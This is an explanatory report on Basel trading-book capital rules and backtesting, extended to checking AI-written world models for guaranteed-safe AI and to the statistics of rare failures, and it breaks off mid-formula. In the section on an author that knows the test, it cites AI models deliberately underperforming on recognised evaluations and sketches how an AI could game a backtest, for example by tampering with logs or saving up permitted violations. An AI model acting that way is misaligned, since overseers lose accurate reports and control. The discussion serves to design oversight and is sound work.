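For each risk factor, the Basel standard requires a bank to have either 100 real prices in a year, or 24 with at least four in every 90-day period. The bank must also show that the data suit the model. A factor that fails is "non-modellable", and the bank holds separate capital for it, based on a stress scenario.

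The separate calculation gives much less credit for diversification. If five unrelated factors could each lose $2 million in their stress scenarios, treating them as independent would give √5 × $2 million, or about $4.5 million. The Basel formula for most such factors assumes that they tend to move together, and gives $7.0 million. Non-modellable factors still belong in the desk's risk model for the PLA test, so a lack of prices doesn't by itself make the desk fail.

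*FRTB regulation*, an article by Pithia and Lagan for the accounting firm Grant Thornton, reports that banks classified significantly more factors as non-modellable under the rule than the Committee had anticipated. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) concluded that the rule can catch factors that trade infrequently but that a bank could model well. ES is already calculated on the assumption that such positions take longer to sell, so the bank can end up holding capital twice for the same illiquidity.

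### Why banks choose the regulator's formula

Bank of Montreal and UBS are already under the new rules, and both chose the standardised approach (Wood, 2026, *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve*). According to the consultancy PwC's *PRA recalibrates FRTB-IMA* (2026), banks are reluctant to use models because of the economics and operational complexity of getting one approved.

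The way a bank combines modelled and standardised desks affects whether a model is worth its cost. Suppose desks A and B would each need $10 million under the standardised approach but partly offset each other, so that together they need $12 million. The bank gets approval for A's model, which gives $6 million. Simply adding the two desks' figures gives 6 + 10 = $16 million, because the sum leaves out the offset. The Basel standard caps the total at the fully standardised $12 million in a case like this, so the bank has paid for a model that cuts A's figure by 40% but doesn't reduce the total requirement.

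British and American regulators now propose to charge the modelled desk's figure plus whatever the other desks add to the standardised total:

6 + (12 − 10) = $8 million.

This gives a bank a reason to start with one or two desks. The Basel output floor still limits the saving, because a bank's total risk-weighted assets can't fall below 72.5% of what the standardised approaches would give. A desk that qualifies one quarter may not qualify the next, so a bank can't rely on the saving when it plans its capital.

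### Three years without automatic failure

On 19 March 2026, the three American banking agencies proposed their version of the standard in a package that would also stop banks using internal models for credit and operational risk. According to *Regulatory Capital* (2026), a bulletin from the OCC, one of the three agencies, the market risk rules would cover the largest banks and any other bank whose trading assets and liabilities total at least $5 billion, or more than 10% of its assets.

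A desk that failed its backtest would lose its model immediately after the quarterly review. But PLA results would have no automatic consequences for the first three years, according to Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026). A desk in the PLA red zone could keep its model, and amber desks would bring no surcharge. During that time, the exception count would again be the only one of the two tests that could automatically remove a desk's model, despite its lenient limits.

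The proposal may also make the PLA test easier to pass. The software company ActiveViam's *The Basel endgame* reports that the proposal drops the Spearman correlation and keeps only the KS test. The hedged desk in the example would then usually pass, as would other desks whose models have the same fault, because their modelled gains and losses have the right distribution but fall on the wrong days.

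The agencies would also divide non-modellable factors into two types. Type A factors, which have too few prices but otherwise suitable data, would enter the ES calculation and attract a separate stress charge. Type B factors would attract only the stress charge.

The agencies took comments until 18 June. They had still not issued a final rule at the end of July, when ISDA's *US Basel III Endgame* (2026) summarised the changes the derivatives industry wanted.

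In Britain, most of the new Basel rules take effect on 1 January 2027, but the rules on internal models for market risk follow a year later, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *PRA consults on adjustments to its market risk internal model approach* (2026). A&O Shearman notes that banks may keep using their existing models until then. In June 2026, the PRA proposed its own three-year period in which a desk would not lose its model for failing the PLA test. Pithia and Lagan say the purpose is to calibrate the thresholds accurately. The PRA would also reduce the minimum number of prices from 24 to 16 for factors with a horizon of more than 20 days, and create an intermediate category much like the American Type A.

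The European Union's temporary relief, described earlier, includes measures for internal models, but it has done little to encourage their use, according to Bautzer (2026) in *Permanent FRTB reforms seen as vital for IMA adoption*. Wilkes (2026) reported in *European Commission plans permanent changes to FRTB* that the European Commission planned to start work on permanent changes later in 2026 to keep European banks on an equal footing with American ones.

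None of this is likely to bring models back on a large scale. Market risk specialists think that several minor differences in the American rules add up to a stronger incentive to use models (Wilkes 2026, *PRA struggles to follow Fed's FRTB modelling moves*). But by November, risk managers expected reforms along American lines to increase model use only slightly, on a limited number of desks (Wilkes 2026, *FRTB revamp won't restore models to past glory, risk managers say*).

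### Is the PLA test too strict?

Three trade associations set out the banks' case in a letter to the American agencies, *ISDA SIFMA IIF Respond to 2026 US Basel III Proposal* (ISDA, SIFMA and IIF, 2026), using figures from the eight largest internationally active US banks. By these figures, market risk-weighted assets would rise by 89% from their level under the current rules if the banks used the standardised approach for everything, and by 30% if they kept models where they now have approval. The total would therefore be about 31% lower with models than with the standardised approach alone. The associations argue that higher requirements raise the cost of hedging and financing for banks' clients.

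The associations support the three-year pause but want supervisors to use it to decide whether the profit and loss attribution test is "fit-for-purpose", and only then to set thresholds. They also want Type A risk factors to stay in expected shortfall without the separate stress charge. The agencies had suggested raising the basic multiplier from 1.5 to 1.70 in exchange, but the associations propose 1.57.

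Their request on approvals is harder to defend. For the first 18 months, they want a desk to qualify if the bank itself has approved the desk's model and judged that it meets the requirements. This would return the decision to the bank, which gains from a low figure, while a failed PLA test would have no automatic effect.

The Basel Committee wants to stop banks from basing capital on models whose simplifications leave out material risks. Supervisors argue that an exception count is bad at finding such models before they cause losses. They also need banks to have another workable way to calculate capital if a model is withdrawn. The OCC describes the new standardised approach as a "credible fallback". Having a fallback makes it easier for supervisors to reject a bad model, which strengthens the deterrent against understating risk.

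For a hedged desk, the correlation test correctly shows that the model explains little of the remaining P&L, but it ignores how small that P&L is. A supervisor could keep the test and also compare the unexplained P&L in dollars with the capital the desk would need without its hedges. A desk with a low correlation and a small dollar error could then pay a surcharge and keep its model. This would need a safeguard, since a desk could enlarge both sides of its hedged positions to make the error look small.

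The three years of monitoring could show whether such a change is needed, because supervisors will have PLA results, exceptions and loss sizes for the same desks. If desks in the red zone later have more exceptions or larger losses beyond VaR than desks in the green zone, the test is correctly identifying poor models. If most red-zone desks are well hedged and have accurate VaRs, the thresholds are wrong. But the evidence will come only from desks that banks choose to model, and banks are unlikely to put forward the ones they expect to fail.

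## Could the same check discipline a world model written by an AI?

Supervisors check a bank's internal model against outcomes because the bank writes the model and gains from a low risk figure. A similar conflict of interest could arise with AI. Some researchers want to control powerful AI systems by proving mathematically that their actions are safe. Such a proof depends on a world model, a mathematical description of how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings. Writing world models by hand is slow, so AI systems may end up writing many of them. A backtest could expose a world model that understates frequent, measurable risks, sometimes within weeks. Finding a penalty that works as higher capital requirements do for banks is harder.

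### A proof that depends on a model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that testing alone can't show that a powerful AI system is safe, because testers may miss a failure and conditions in use may differ from those in the test. It proposes a system with three parts. The world model predicts what will happen if the AI takes a given action. The safety specification defines mathematically which outcomes are acceptable. The verifier uses the world model to check whether the action meets the specification, and produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that outsiders can check.

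For a self-driving car, the specification might limit the chance of a collision, and the world model would describe the road, the weather and the behaviour of other drivers. If the model leaves out black ice, the car can skid into a wall even though the proof is valid.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for this dependence. Suppose the world model is wrong with probability at most ε in each time step, and the AI provably meets the specification in the model for n steps. It then meets the specification in reality with probability at least

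(1 − ε)^n.

With an error probability of 0.01% an hour, this is 98.3% for a week but only 42% for a year. That is a good reason to approve a system for a limited period, as the proposal suggests, and then verify it again. But the proof doesn't supply ε, so someone has to estimate it by comparing the model with the world.

One objection is that the world is too complicated for any model to be accurate enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. For example, where human behaviour is unpredictable, the model can allow a range of behaviours and the verifier can check the specification against each one. They add that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reply, but making the assumptions explicit doesn't ensure that they are correct.

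### How would anyone know the model is right?

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked:

| Level | World model | Main check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; the training data contain hidden assumptions about the world | – |
| 1 | A simulator learned from data, whose workings nobody can read | – |
| 2 | A learned system that generates many possible causal models | Whether it gives enough weight to models that people have written, such as those in the scientific literature |
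| 3 | One or more causal models, possibly written with the help of AI | Human experts audit all of it |
| 4 | A simplified model of real phenomena | A proof that it is consistent with the laws of physics |
| 5 | None; the specification has to hold in every possible world | – |

A language model could write a world model as a computer program. Dalrymple and colleagues place this approach at level 2 or 3, or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit the program. They expect predictive accuracy to be one of the approach's main difficulties.

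The checks in the table all take place before the AI acts. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest watching, once the AI is running, for signs that the world model is inaccurate, and handing control to a trustworthy backup system if any appear. They leave open how much disagreement between the model and the world should count as a sign, a threshold that the traffic-light test sets for banks.

An AI regulator would be in much the same position as a bank supervisor. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes one possible arrangement in which AI developers model the risks of their own systems, independent experts audit the models, and regulators compare the results with fixed limits before allowing deployment. A developer would then gain from a low risk estimate, as a bank does. If an AI system writes the model, the developer may not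 fully understand it either.

### From gatekeeper to toolkit

Dalrymple led a programme based on these ideas, Safeguarded AI, at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder. The original plan, published in early 2024, was to demonstrate AI with mathematical guarantees in safety-critical work, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verifying "gatekeeper".

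In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have developed specialised AI systems. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general-purpose models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. The agency moved £18 million to software tools for modelling and verification.

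Ammann, who now directs the programme, adds in its revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme runs until the end of 2027 and is focusing first on cybersecurity. It still plans to check incoming observations against the mathematical model while a system is running.

The change of plan makes the quality of world models more important. Ammann writes that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, trust comes to depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people have to audit carefully. Those assumptions can be fairly narrow for software, such as which inputs a program will receive and what an attacker can do, but they cover much more of the world for a power grid or a hospital.

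### What language models write

Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, tested whether language models can turn a written description of a situation into a faithful world model. They used five language models and 44 scenarios, including simple games, decisions about scarce resources, and situations that depend on local customs. Each world model had to list the players, the possible states, each player's available actions, the probability of moving from one state to another, and what each player can observe.

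The clearest results come from nine games for which the researchers had written their own reference models. Each language model tried three times to model each game, producing 135 world models in total. All but one passed a mechanical audit, which checked, for example, that the probabilities added up to one and that the world model's states and actions were consistent.

The researchers then compared the structure of the 134 valid models with the references, ignoring differences in names and order. Coverage is the share of the reference's structure that the generated model reproduces, and precision is the share of the generated model's structure that the reference justifies. The F1 score combines them:

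F1 = 2 × coverage × precision / (coverage + precision).

Only 28 of the 134 matched their reference exactly, and the average F1 was 0.37:

| Language model | Average coverage | Average precision | Average F1 | Exact matches out of 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 9 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 4 |
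| Claude Opus 5 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 1 |

In the games, the language models mostly added things that weren't in the reference. In one game, Claude Opus 5 invented bid amounts that the instructions had ruled out and produced a model with 101 states. In the open-ended situations, four of the five language models more often left things out. The results also varied between attempts. All three attempts matched the reference in only four of the 45 combinations of language model and game.

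An exact match is a strict standard, because two people could describe the same situation correctly at different levels of detail. In some games all five language models departed widely from the reference, and Djaffal and colleagues think this suggests that those games allow several reasonable descriptions. The comparison covers only the first three moves. The researchers switched off the language models' extended reasoning, which may have lowered the scores. They didn't test whether the differences would lead an AI to choose worse actions. The invented bids are an error, but we can't tell from the study how many of the other 105 mismatches are errors too.

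It does show that a mechanical audit is far too weak to establish that a world model is faithful. Comparing the model's structure with a reference reveals more, much as the PLA test reveals risk factors missing from a bank's model. But in most real situations nobody has a reference, so the main independent standard left is what happens when the AI acts.

### What a backtest would need

The banking rules suggest five requirements:

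| Requirement | In banking | For an AI's world model |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts fixed in advance | The bank calculates VaR the evening before | The operator stores each forecast before the AI acts |
| Outcomes that the forecaster doesn't control | Market prices largely determine P&L | Sensors and records that the AI can't alter |
| Enough comparable cases | About 250 trading days a year | Many forecasts of the same kind of event |
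| A graded penalty | A higher capital multiplier | Wider safety margins or fewer permissions |
| A safe fallback | The standardised approach | A simpler backup system |

Recording forecasts before the events happen is especially important for AI, because a language model's training data may include reports of past events. FutureSearch, a company that tests AI forecasters on past questions, found no sign that Claude Opus 5 had prior knowledge of the outcomes. But it couldn't rule out that the model's more recent training had helped it search for the right information.

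Others have suggested parts of this scheme. *Admissibility Alignment*, a January 2026 paper, treats errors in simulators and learned world models as "model risk", the term banks use, and asks developers to report calibration procedures "analogous to backtesting in finance". *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for continuously monitoring AI systems, would compare the predicted probabilities of exceeding a risk budget with independently audited outcomes where these exist. Nobody appears to have proposed the whole banking arrangement for AI-written world models, in which a record of failures leads to graded penalties and finally to the loss of the model. Applying it to AI is therefore an inference from banking practice.

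### AI forecasters already have a record

The forecasting website Metaculus already checks AI predictions against outcomes. In its tournament in early 2026, 173 AI forecasting programs, or bots, gave probabilities on questions such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professional human forecasters answered 99 of the questions, and Metaculus hid their forecasts so that the bots couldn't copy them.

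Metaculus compared the professionals with a team of the ten best bots, using a score on which zero means both teams did equally well. The bots scored −20.0 in the second quarter of 2025 (95% confidence interval −28.6 to −11.4) and −1.3 in early 2026 (−4.9 to 2.4). *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a score of −0.26 for the next tournament, a difference well within the range of chance.

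De Neufville (2026) reported in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that bots held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to humans and bots, and judged that AI was now close to human performance. A year earlier, de Neufville had written that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. These results show that scoring outcomes can measure a large change in an AI's ability without anyone looking inside the system.

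About 100 questions were enough to detect a gap of 20 points but not one of 1.3. From the width of the 2026 interval, the score varied by about 18 points from question to question (one standard deviation). With that much variation, an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 1.25 points at the usual 5% level would take

n = [(1.96 + 0.84) × 18.1 / 1.25]² ≈ 1,650 questions,

or about 17 tournaments of that size. As with bank backtests, a year of data reveals large faults and misses moderate ones.

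Metaculus ranks forecasters against one another, while a bank's backtest compares a model with its own stated probability. A ranking needs a good benchmark. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes how close AI forecasters now are to the best humans on another test, ForecastBench. But some ForecastBench questions come with a current market price. *The copier line*, an analysis from August 2026, found that 442 of 527 forecasters scored worse than the price they had been shown, and that none demonstrably beat it. A program that copied the price would have outscored most of them without using any other information about the questions.

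This is only indirect evidence about world models that guide actions, because a controller's forecast helps determine what the controller does next, while a bot's forecast of Tesla's deliveries doesn't change how many cars Tesla delivers.

### A cooling system with a 1% bound

In an invented example, an AI system runs the cooling of a data centre, where the temperature should stay below 27°C. Before each hour, the AI proposes settings. The verifier approves them only if, according to the world model, the room has at most a 1% chance of exceeding the limit during that hour. The operator counts a violation when an hour begins below 27°C and the temperature then goes above it. Hours that begin above the limit don't count, so one long hot spell is a single violation.

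An e-process, the running bet used in e-backtesting, can test the 1% bound. The bet is the same as for a 99% VaR, with hourly violations in place of daily exceptions. The test stays valid even if the hours aren't independent and the AI changes its settings in response to earlier results, because the bound applies to each hour given everything that happened before it.

With a stake of 2%, the tester's wealth, which starts at $1, is multiplied by 0.98 after an ordinary hour and by 2.98 after a violation. The operator decides in advance to lower the target temperature when wealth reaches 5, and to switch to a backup controller when it reaches 20. If the bound is right, the chance of ever reaching those levels is at most 20% and 5%. Here is an invented record:

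| Hour of violation | Violations so far | Wealth afterwards | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 1.7 | None |
| 75 | 2 | 2.0 | None |
| 110 | 3 | 3.0 | None |
| 150 | 4 | 4.1 | None |
| 165 | 5 | 9.3 | Lower the target temperature |
| 190 | 6 | 17.0 | Keep the lower target |
| 205 | 7 | 38.2 | Switch to the backup controller |

A correct bound would allow about two violations in 205 hours. Since the verifier has checked the proof, the fault probably lies in the world model, the sensors or the cooling equipment.

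Engineers can then look for the fault, which is easier if the world model is readable. When a VaR model fails its backtest, risk managers can trace the failure to a component such as an outdated price series, as a former regulator points out in *When AI models malfunction, address the problem not the math*. A large language model can't be separated into components like this. If it has written the world model as an ordinary program, however, engineers can rerun the seven hours and might find that the program underestimates the heat from a new row of servers.

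Hourly forecasts also provide data much faster than daily ones. If violations really occur in 3% of hours, wealth takes an average of about 260 hours, or 11 days, to reach 20. If they occur in 2% of hours, a stake of 1% works better, and wealth reaches 20 in about 830 hours, or five weeks. A bank supervisor needs roughly as many daily forecasts to detect faults of these sizes, which takes one year for the larger fault and more than three for the smaller.

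Collecting data faster doesn't make it more varied. Eleven days of data from March reveal little about how the model would handle a July heatwave, just as a calm year does little to expose a VaR model that reacts slowly. A bound on how often the temperature exceeds the limit also doesn't restrict how hot the room gets when it does. The method works much better for a 1% hourly risk than for a catastrophic one, because the tester would have almost no catastrophes to count.

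### Outcomes only for the actions taken

A bank can calculate what almost any portfolio would have gained or lost yesterday, because it knows how prices moved and its own trades usually have little effect on them. But a controller has data only on what happened under the settings it chose.

A world model's errors become more dangerous when a controller uses the model to choose the safest setting. Suppose ten settings each have a true violation rate of 1%, but the model predicts 0.5% for five of them and 1.5% for the others. The average prediction is correct, but the controller always chooses one of the first five, so violations occur twice as often as predicted. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) lists this preference for over-optimistic predictions among the reasons why predictive accuracy alone doesn't establish safety.

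A backtest of the running controller would catch this error, because it tests the model on the settings the controller chooses. A test on old records, from when people chose the settings, could miss it. The backtest can't reveal errors about settings the controller always rejects. Those errors mostly make the controller too cautious, which wastes electricity but isn't dangerous. They become important if the operator gives the controller a new goal, such as cutting costs, and it starts to use settings with no record.

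Human intervention can also hide outcomes. If an engineer opens a vent just before the room overheats, the log shows no violation. The operator could count every such intervention as a violation, which would produce some false alarms but stop attentive staff from making a bad model look good.

The AI may also change its surroundings. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of people who get used to self-driving cars and start driving more aggressively around them, so that the cars' good safety record no longer applies. Banks occasionally have this problem too, as JPMorgan did when its credit positions became too large to sell. For an AI that controls traffic or prices, it could be normal. The e-process remains valid because it tests each new forecast against what happens next, but a good record from before the change is less reassuring.

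### A model that changes every week

Banks revise their models too, but an AI could rewrite its world model every week or even every hour. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) points out that existing bank guidance largely assumes a validated model behaves consistently between reviews. American regulators replaced their main guidance on model risk in April 2026, but the new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI (*R-BED*, 2026), so even banks have no ready-made rule for a model that an AI keeps rewriting.

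If the operator restarts the test with every weekly revision, the test covers only 168 forecasts per version. A version with violations in 3% of hours would typically raise the tester's wealth to about 9 by the end of its week, which is suspicious but below the alarm threshold of 20. Weekly restarts also create 52 chances a year of a false alarm.

The operator could instead keep one account running across all versions. The bet then tests whether the process that writes the models keeps producing correct bounds, which is often more useful to know when an AI is the author, because the next version will come from the same source. But an improved version still carries the bad record of earlier ones, and a good record can hide a new version's faults.

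That second problem is serious because after 1,000 hours without a violation, the tester has lost nearly all the imaginary money and would need 22 violations in consecutive counted hours to reach 20. With a weekly restart, six would always be enough. A sensible operator would probably run both tests, investigate any alarm from the weekly one, and reserve the heavier penalty for alarms from the long-running one. Betting less during quiet periods would also help, because the tester would keep more money for later.

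### When the author knows the test

An AI may know how its operator tests the world model, just as a bank knows how its supervisor counts exceptions. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) cites experiments in which advanced AI models deliberately performed worse on evaluations that they recognised. A backtest of a running system is less exposed to this because it counts every hour of operation, leaving no separate test to recognise. An AI that behaves well whenever it might be tested therefore has to behave well all the time.

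An AI that wanted to cause harm could still exploit the rules by building up a long clean record and then using the violations it is still allowed, or by staying within the 1% limit while making each violation worse. It might also tamper with the temperature log, so the outcomes have to come from sensors it can't control. A backtest can detect a model that is wrong in ordinary operation, but it gives little protection against an author that plans a single harmful act.

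Overstating risk is a less attractive way to pass the test, because a bank that reports too high a VaR has to hold more capital. Similarly, if an AI's world model exaggerates the chance of a violation, the verifier rejects many useful actions. The operator therefore has a reason to want an accurate model, as long as the test catches models that are too optimistic.

### What could take the place of capital?

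The multiplier is a convenient penalty because it raises the capital a bank must hold. Capital is measured in money and costs the bank something, supervisors can require more of it in small steps, and it absorbs losses whatever their cause.

The cooling system's safety margin is fairly similar to a bank's capital requirement. Suppose the world model implies that the temperature varies around its target with a standard deviation of 1°C. To keep violations to 1% of hours, the AI sets the target 2.33°C below the limit. If violations occur in 3% of hours and the variation is normal, the true standard deviation is 2.33/1.88, or about 1.24°C, and the margin has to grow to about 2.9°C. The Basel additions come from the same calculation, applied to trading losses instead of temperatures. The extra cooling costs the operator money, which gives the operator a reason to improve the model.

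A bank's capital can cover a loss from any source, but the margin protects only against overheating. An AI agent that writes software, sends messages and buys supplies has no single margin to widen. Mehta proposes a broader substitute, adapted from Basel's capital rules, for AI systems that developers use internally. Riskier systems would face tighter controls, including isolation from networks, limits on the tools they can use, slower deployment and compulsory audits. One of the measures used to set these controls multiplies a system's computing power by its autonomy and its reach. The others reflect how much experts have tested the system and how consistently it behaves under pressure.

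Regulators could add a record of failed forecasts to these measures, but its effect would be hard to calibrate. The Basel Committee could calculate roughly how much extra capital makes up for a VaR with 98% coverage, but there is no similar calculation for how much network isolation makes up for a world model that underestimates some harm by half. Regulators would have to set the steps by judgement, at least at first, and then see whether they reduced the harm.

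The final penalty, withdrawing the model, needs a fallback that people are willing to use. For the data centre, the fallback could be a simple thermostat that runs every cooler at full power, which is expensive but safe. A self-driving car can't switch off on a motorway, so Dalrymple and colleagues want a backup that can bring the system to a safe state. In a thesis, Ammann envisages certifying the main controller, the monitor and the backup together. If no simpler system or available staff could take over an AI's work, the operator will be reluctant to withdraw the AI, however bad its record.

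## At what event frequency does checking against outcomes fail?

To detect that a risk is twice as high as a model claims, a tester needs a record long enough for the model to predict about eight events. That takes a little over three years of trading days for a 1% daily risk and about 32,000 years for a one-in-a-million daily risk. When the record is too short, engineers and regulators have to replace the missing events with assumptions, and their conclusion is reliable only if those assumptions are.

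### What a clean record proves

Suppose an event has probability p on each trial, and n independent trials pass without one. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The tester can reject any value of p for which this chance is below 5%. The borderline value satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This gives the rule of three, which says that if no events occur in n trials, the rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. The limit rises to about 4.7/n with one event and 6.3/n with two.

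A bank with no exceptions in 250 days has shown only that its exception rate is below about 1.2%, at 95% confidence. It would need 299 days without an exception to show, at the same confidence, that the rate is below 1%.

It is easy to read too much into a clean record. Suppose a company's cars have driven a million miles without a failure, and the company concludes that their failure rate is below one in a million miles. Cars with a rate of exactly one in a million would have a 37% chance of the same clean record, so the confidence in the claim is only

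1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%.

Even cars that fail twice as often as the company claims would have a 14% chance of driving a million miles without a failure. The company needs three million failure-free miles for 95% confidence. However, Kalra and Paddock (2016) note in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, that the car industry sometimes accepts 50% confidence for vehicle components, and the company's claim would meet that standard.

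Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, approach the problem by asking how long a system will keep working. If the tester starts with no view about the failure rate and sees t hours without a failure, the probability of at least s more hours without one is

t/(t + s).

The system therefore has a 50% chance of running without failure for another period as long as the one already observed. A tester who wants a 50% chance of a billion hours without failure would first have to observe a billion hours without failure.

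A tester with good reason to trust the system can start from a more favourable belief, but the result then depends mostly on that belief. In the simplest version of the calculation, the median time to the next failure equals the median the tester assumed at the start plus the hours of testing without a failure. To reach a median of a million hours after a failure-free 1,000-hour test, the tester must have assumed 999,000 hours beforehand.

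### How the number of trials grows

The earlier calculation for a 1% risk extends to rarer events. If a tester wants at most 5% false alarms and an 80% chance of detecting a doubled rate, the number of trials is roughly

n ≈ (1.645 + 0.842 × √2)² / p ≈ 8/p.

| Claimed rate | Clean trials needed to support it | Trials needed to detect a doubled rate | At one per trading day | At one an hour | At one a second |
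|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 800 | 3.2 years | 33 days | 13 minutes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 8,000 | 32 years | 11 months | 2.2 hours |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 8 million | 32,000 years | 913 years | 3 months |

The last three columns show how long it takes to detect the doubled rate. The frequency at which the check fails depends on how quickly comparable trials accumulate. For example, a one-in-a-million error in a program that handles a request every second is easier to check than a trading loss with a 1% chance of occurring each day.

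Large errors in a claimed event rate are much easier to find than small ones. If the true rate is ten times the claimed rate p, a tester who rejects the claim after two events needs about 0.3/p trials. That is 300 trials for a claim of one in 1,000, and 300,000 for a claim of one in a million.

### Software that should almost never fail

Airliners are usually required to have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and an aircraft has many critical systems.

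In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long it would take to test a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. One copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before it failed. With 10,000 copies running side by side, the first failure would still take 114 years on average, and a single failure is too little evidence for a reliable estimate.

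The result depends on how often the software has to act. A flight-control program handles about ten inputs a second, each of which could trigger a fault. Butler and Finelli find that if a program handled only one input a day, which is rare for a real-time system, and each test took a tenth of a second, 1.3 years of testing would be enough to expect one failure.

Fixing faults as they appear doesn't help enough either. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the failure probability fell from 98% per input to less than 0.1% as programmers removed the first six bugs. If that trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 bugs, but finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. The most frequent faults show up first, so each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it improves the program less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from large systems in which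 about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

The aviation guidance of the time set no numerical limit for software errors, on the grounds that no available method could estimate them with enough confidence. It directed developers to follow good practice instead. British nuclear guidance was more cautious and never allowed designers to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed more protection had to get it from separate safety systems.

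The problem persists. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, which revisits their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) report that a proposed British reactor needed a protection system with a failure probability of no more than one in a billion per demand, a hundred times stricter than the requirement for the Sizewell B plant 20 years earlier. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, one part of the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, while another part states that such tests can hardly demonstrate the reliability required.

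### Driverless cars after 270 million miles

Driverless cars offer a rare chance to compare an estimate of the evidence needed with the evidence that later arrived. In 2013 American drivers had 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to match or beat those rates with 95% confidence:

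| Aim | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show that the rate is no higher, with no events at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Have an 80% chance of showing a true improvement of 20% | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to drive the miles in the first figure on deaths and about 500 years to drive those in the last.

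By the end of June 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver, close to the 275 million needed to compare its death rate with that of human drivers if no deaths had occurred. But in September 2025, a motorcyclist hit one of its cars from behind as it was pulling off the road to park, landed in front of another vehicle and died in hospital, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*. This death belongs in the comparison because the human benchmark counts deaths whoever is at fault. Even if it were the only death, the required distance would rise to about 435 million miles.

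The estimate of 11 billion miles assumes that driverless cars are only 20% safer than human drivers. If their true death rate were 80% lower, 580 million miles would give a better than 80% chance of showing that they are safer. Waymo drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, and at that pace it would reach 580 million around the end of 2027.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that estimates in the billions of miles rely on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. This is fair, but it doesn't affect the estimate of 275 million miles, which comes from the binomial formula. It also makes little difference to the estimate of 11 billion miles, because cars with the assumed death rate would have about 100 deaths over that distance, enough for the normal distribution to work well.

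The evidence on injuries is already strong. Waymo reports 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, an 82% reduction, which implies about 185 crashes instead of more than 1,000. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, an independent study by an insurer-funded American road-safety institute, found 81% fewer injury crashes over about 50 million miles. These differences are too large to be due to chance.

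Waymo's record applies only to conditions like those in which the company collected it. Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. The national death rate also includes country roads, so it isn't an ideal benchmark for Waymo's cars.

### One bad year in a thousand

From 2004 the Basel rules let banks use internal models to calculate capital for credit risk and for operational risk, which includes losses from fraud, lawsuits and system failures. The capital was meant to cover a year's losses with 99.9% probability, so a correct model should have, on average, one exception in a thousand years.

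If a one-year 99.9% value-at-risk model is correct, the chance of ten years without a loss above its forecast is 99%. If losses exceed the forecast ten times too often, the chance is still 90%, so ten years of data barely distinguish the two cases. By the formulas above, it would take about 300 years to detect the tenfold error and 8,000 to detect a doubled rate.

Supervisors can check parts of a credit model more often. If a bank has 10,000 borrowers, each with a 1% chance of default in a year, it expects 100 defaults, and a count of 200 would be a strong warning. But the 99.9% loss depends mainly on how many borrowers default together in a very bad year. The Basel formula for this worst-case default rate is

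Φ[ (Φ⁻¹(PD) + √ρ × Φ⁻¹(0.999)) / √(1 − ρ) ],

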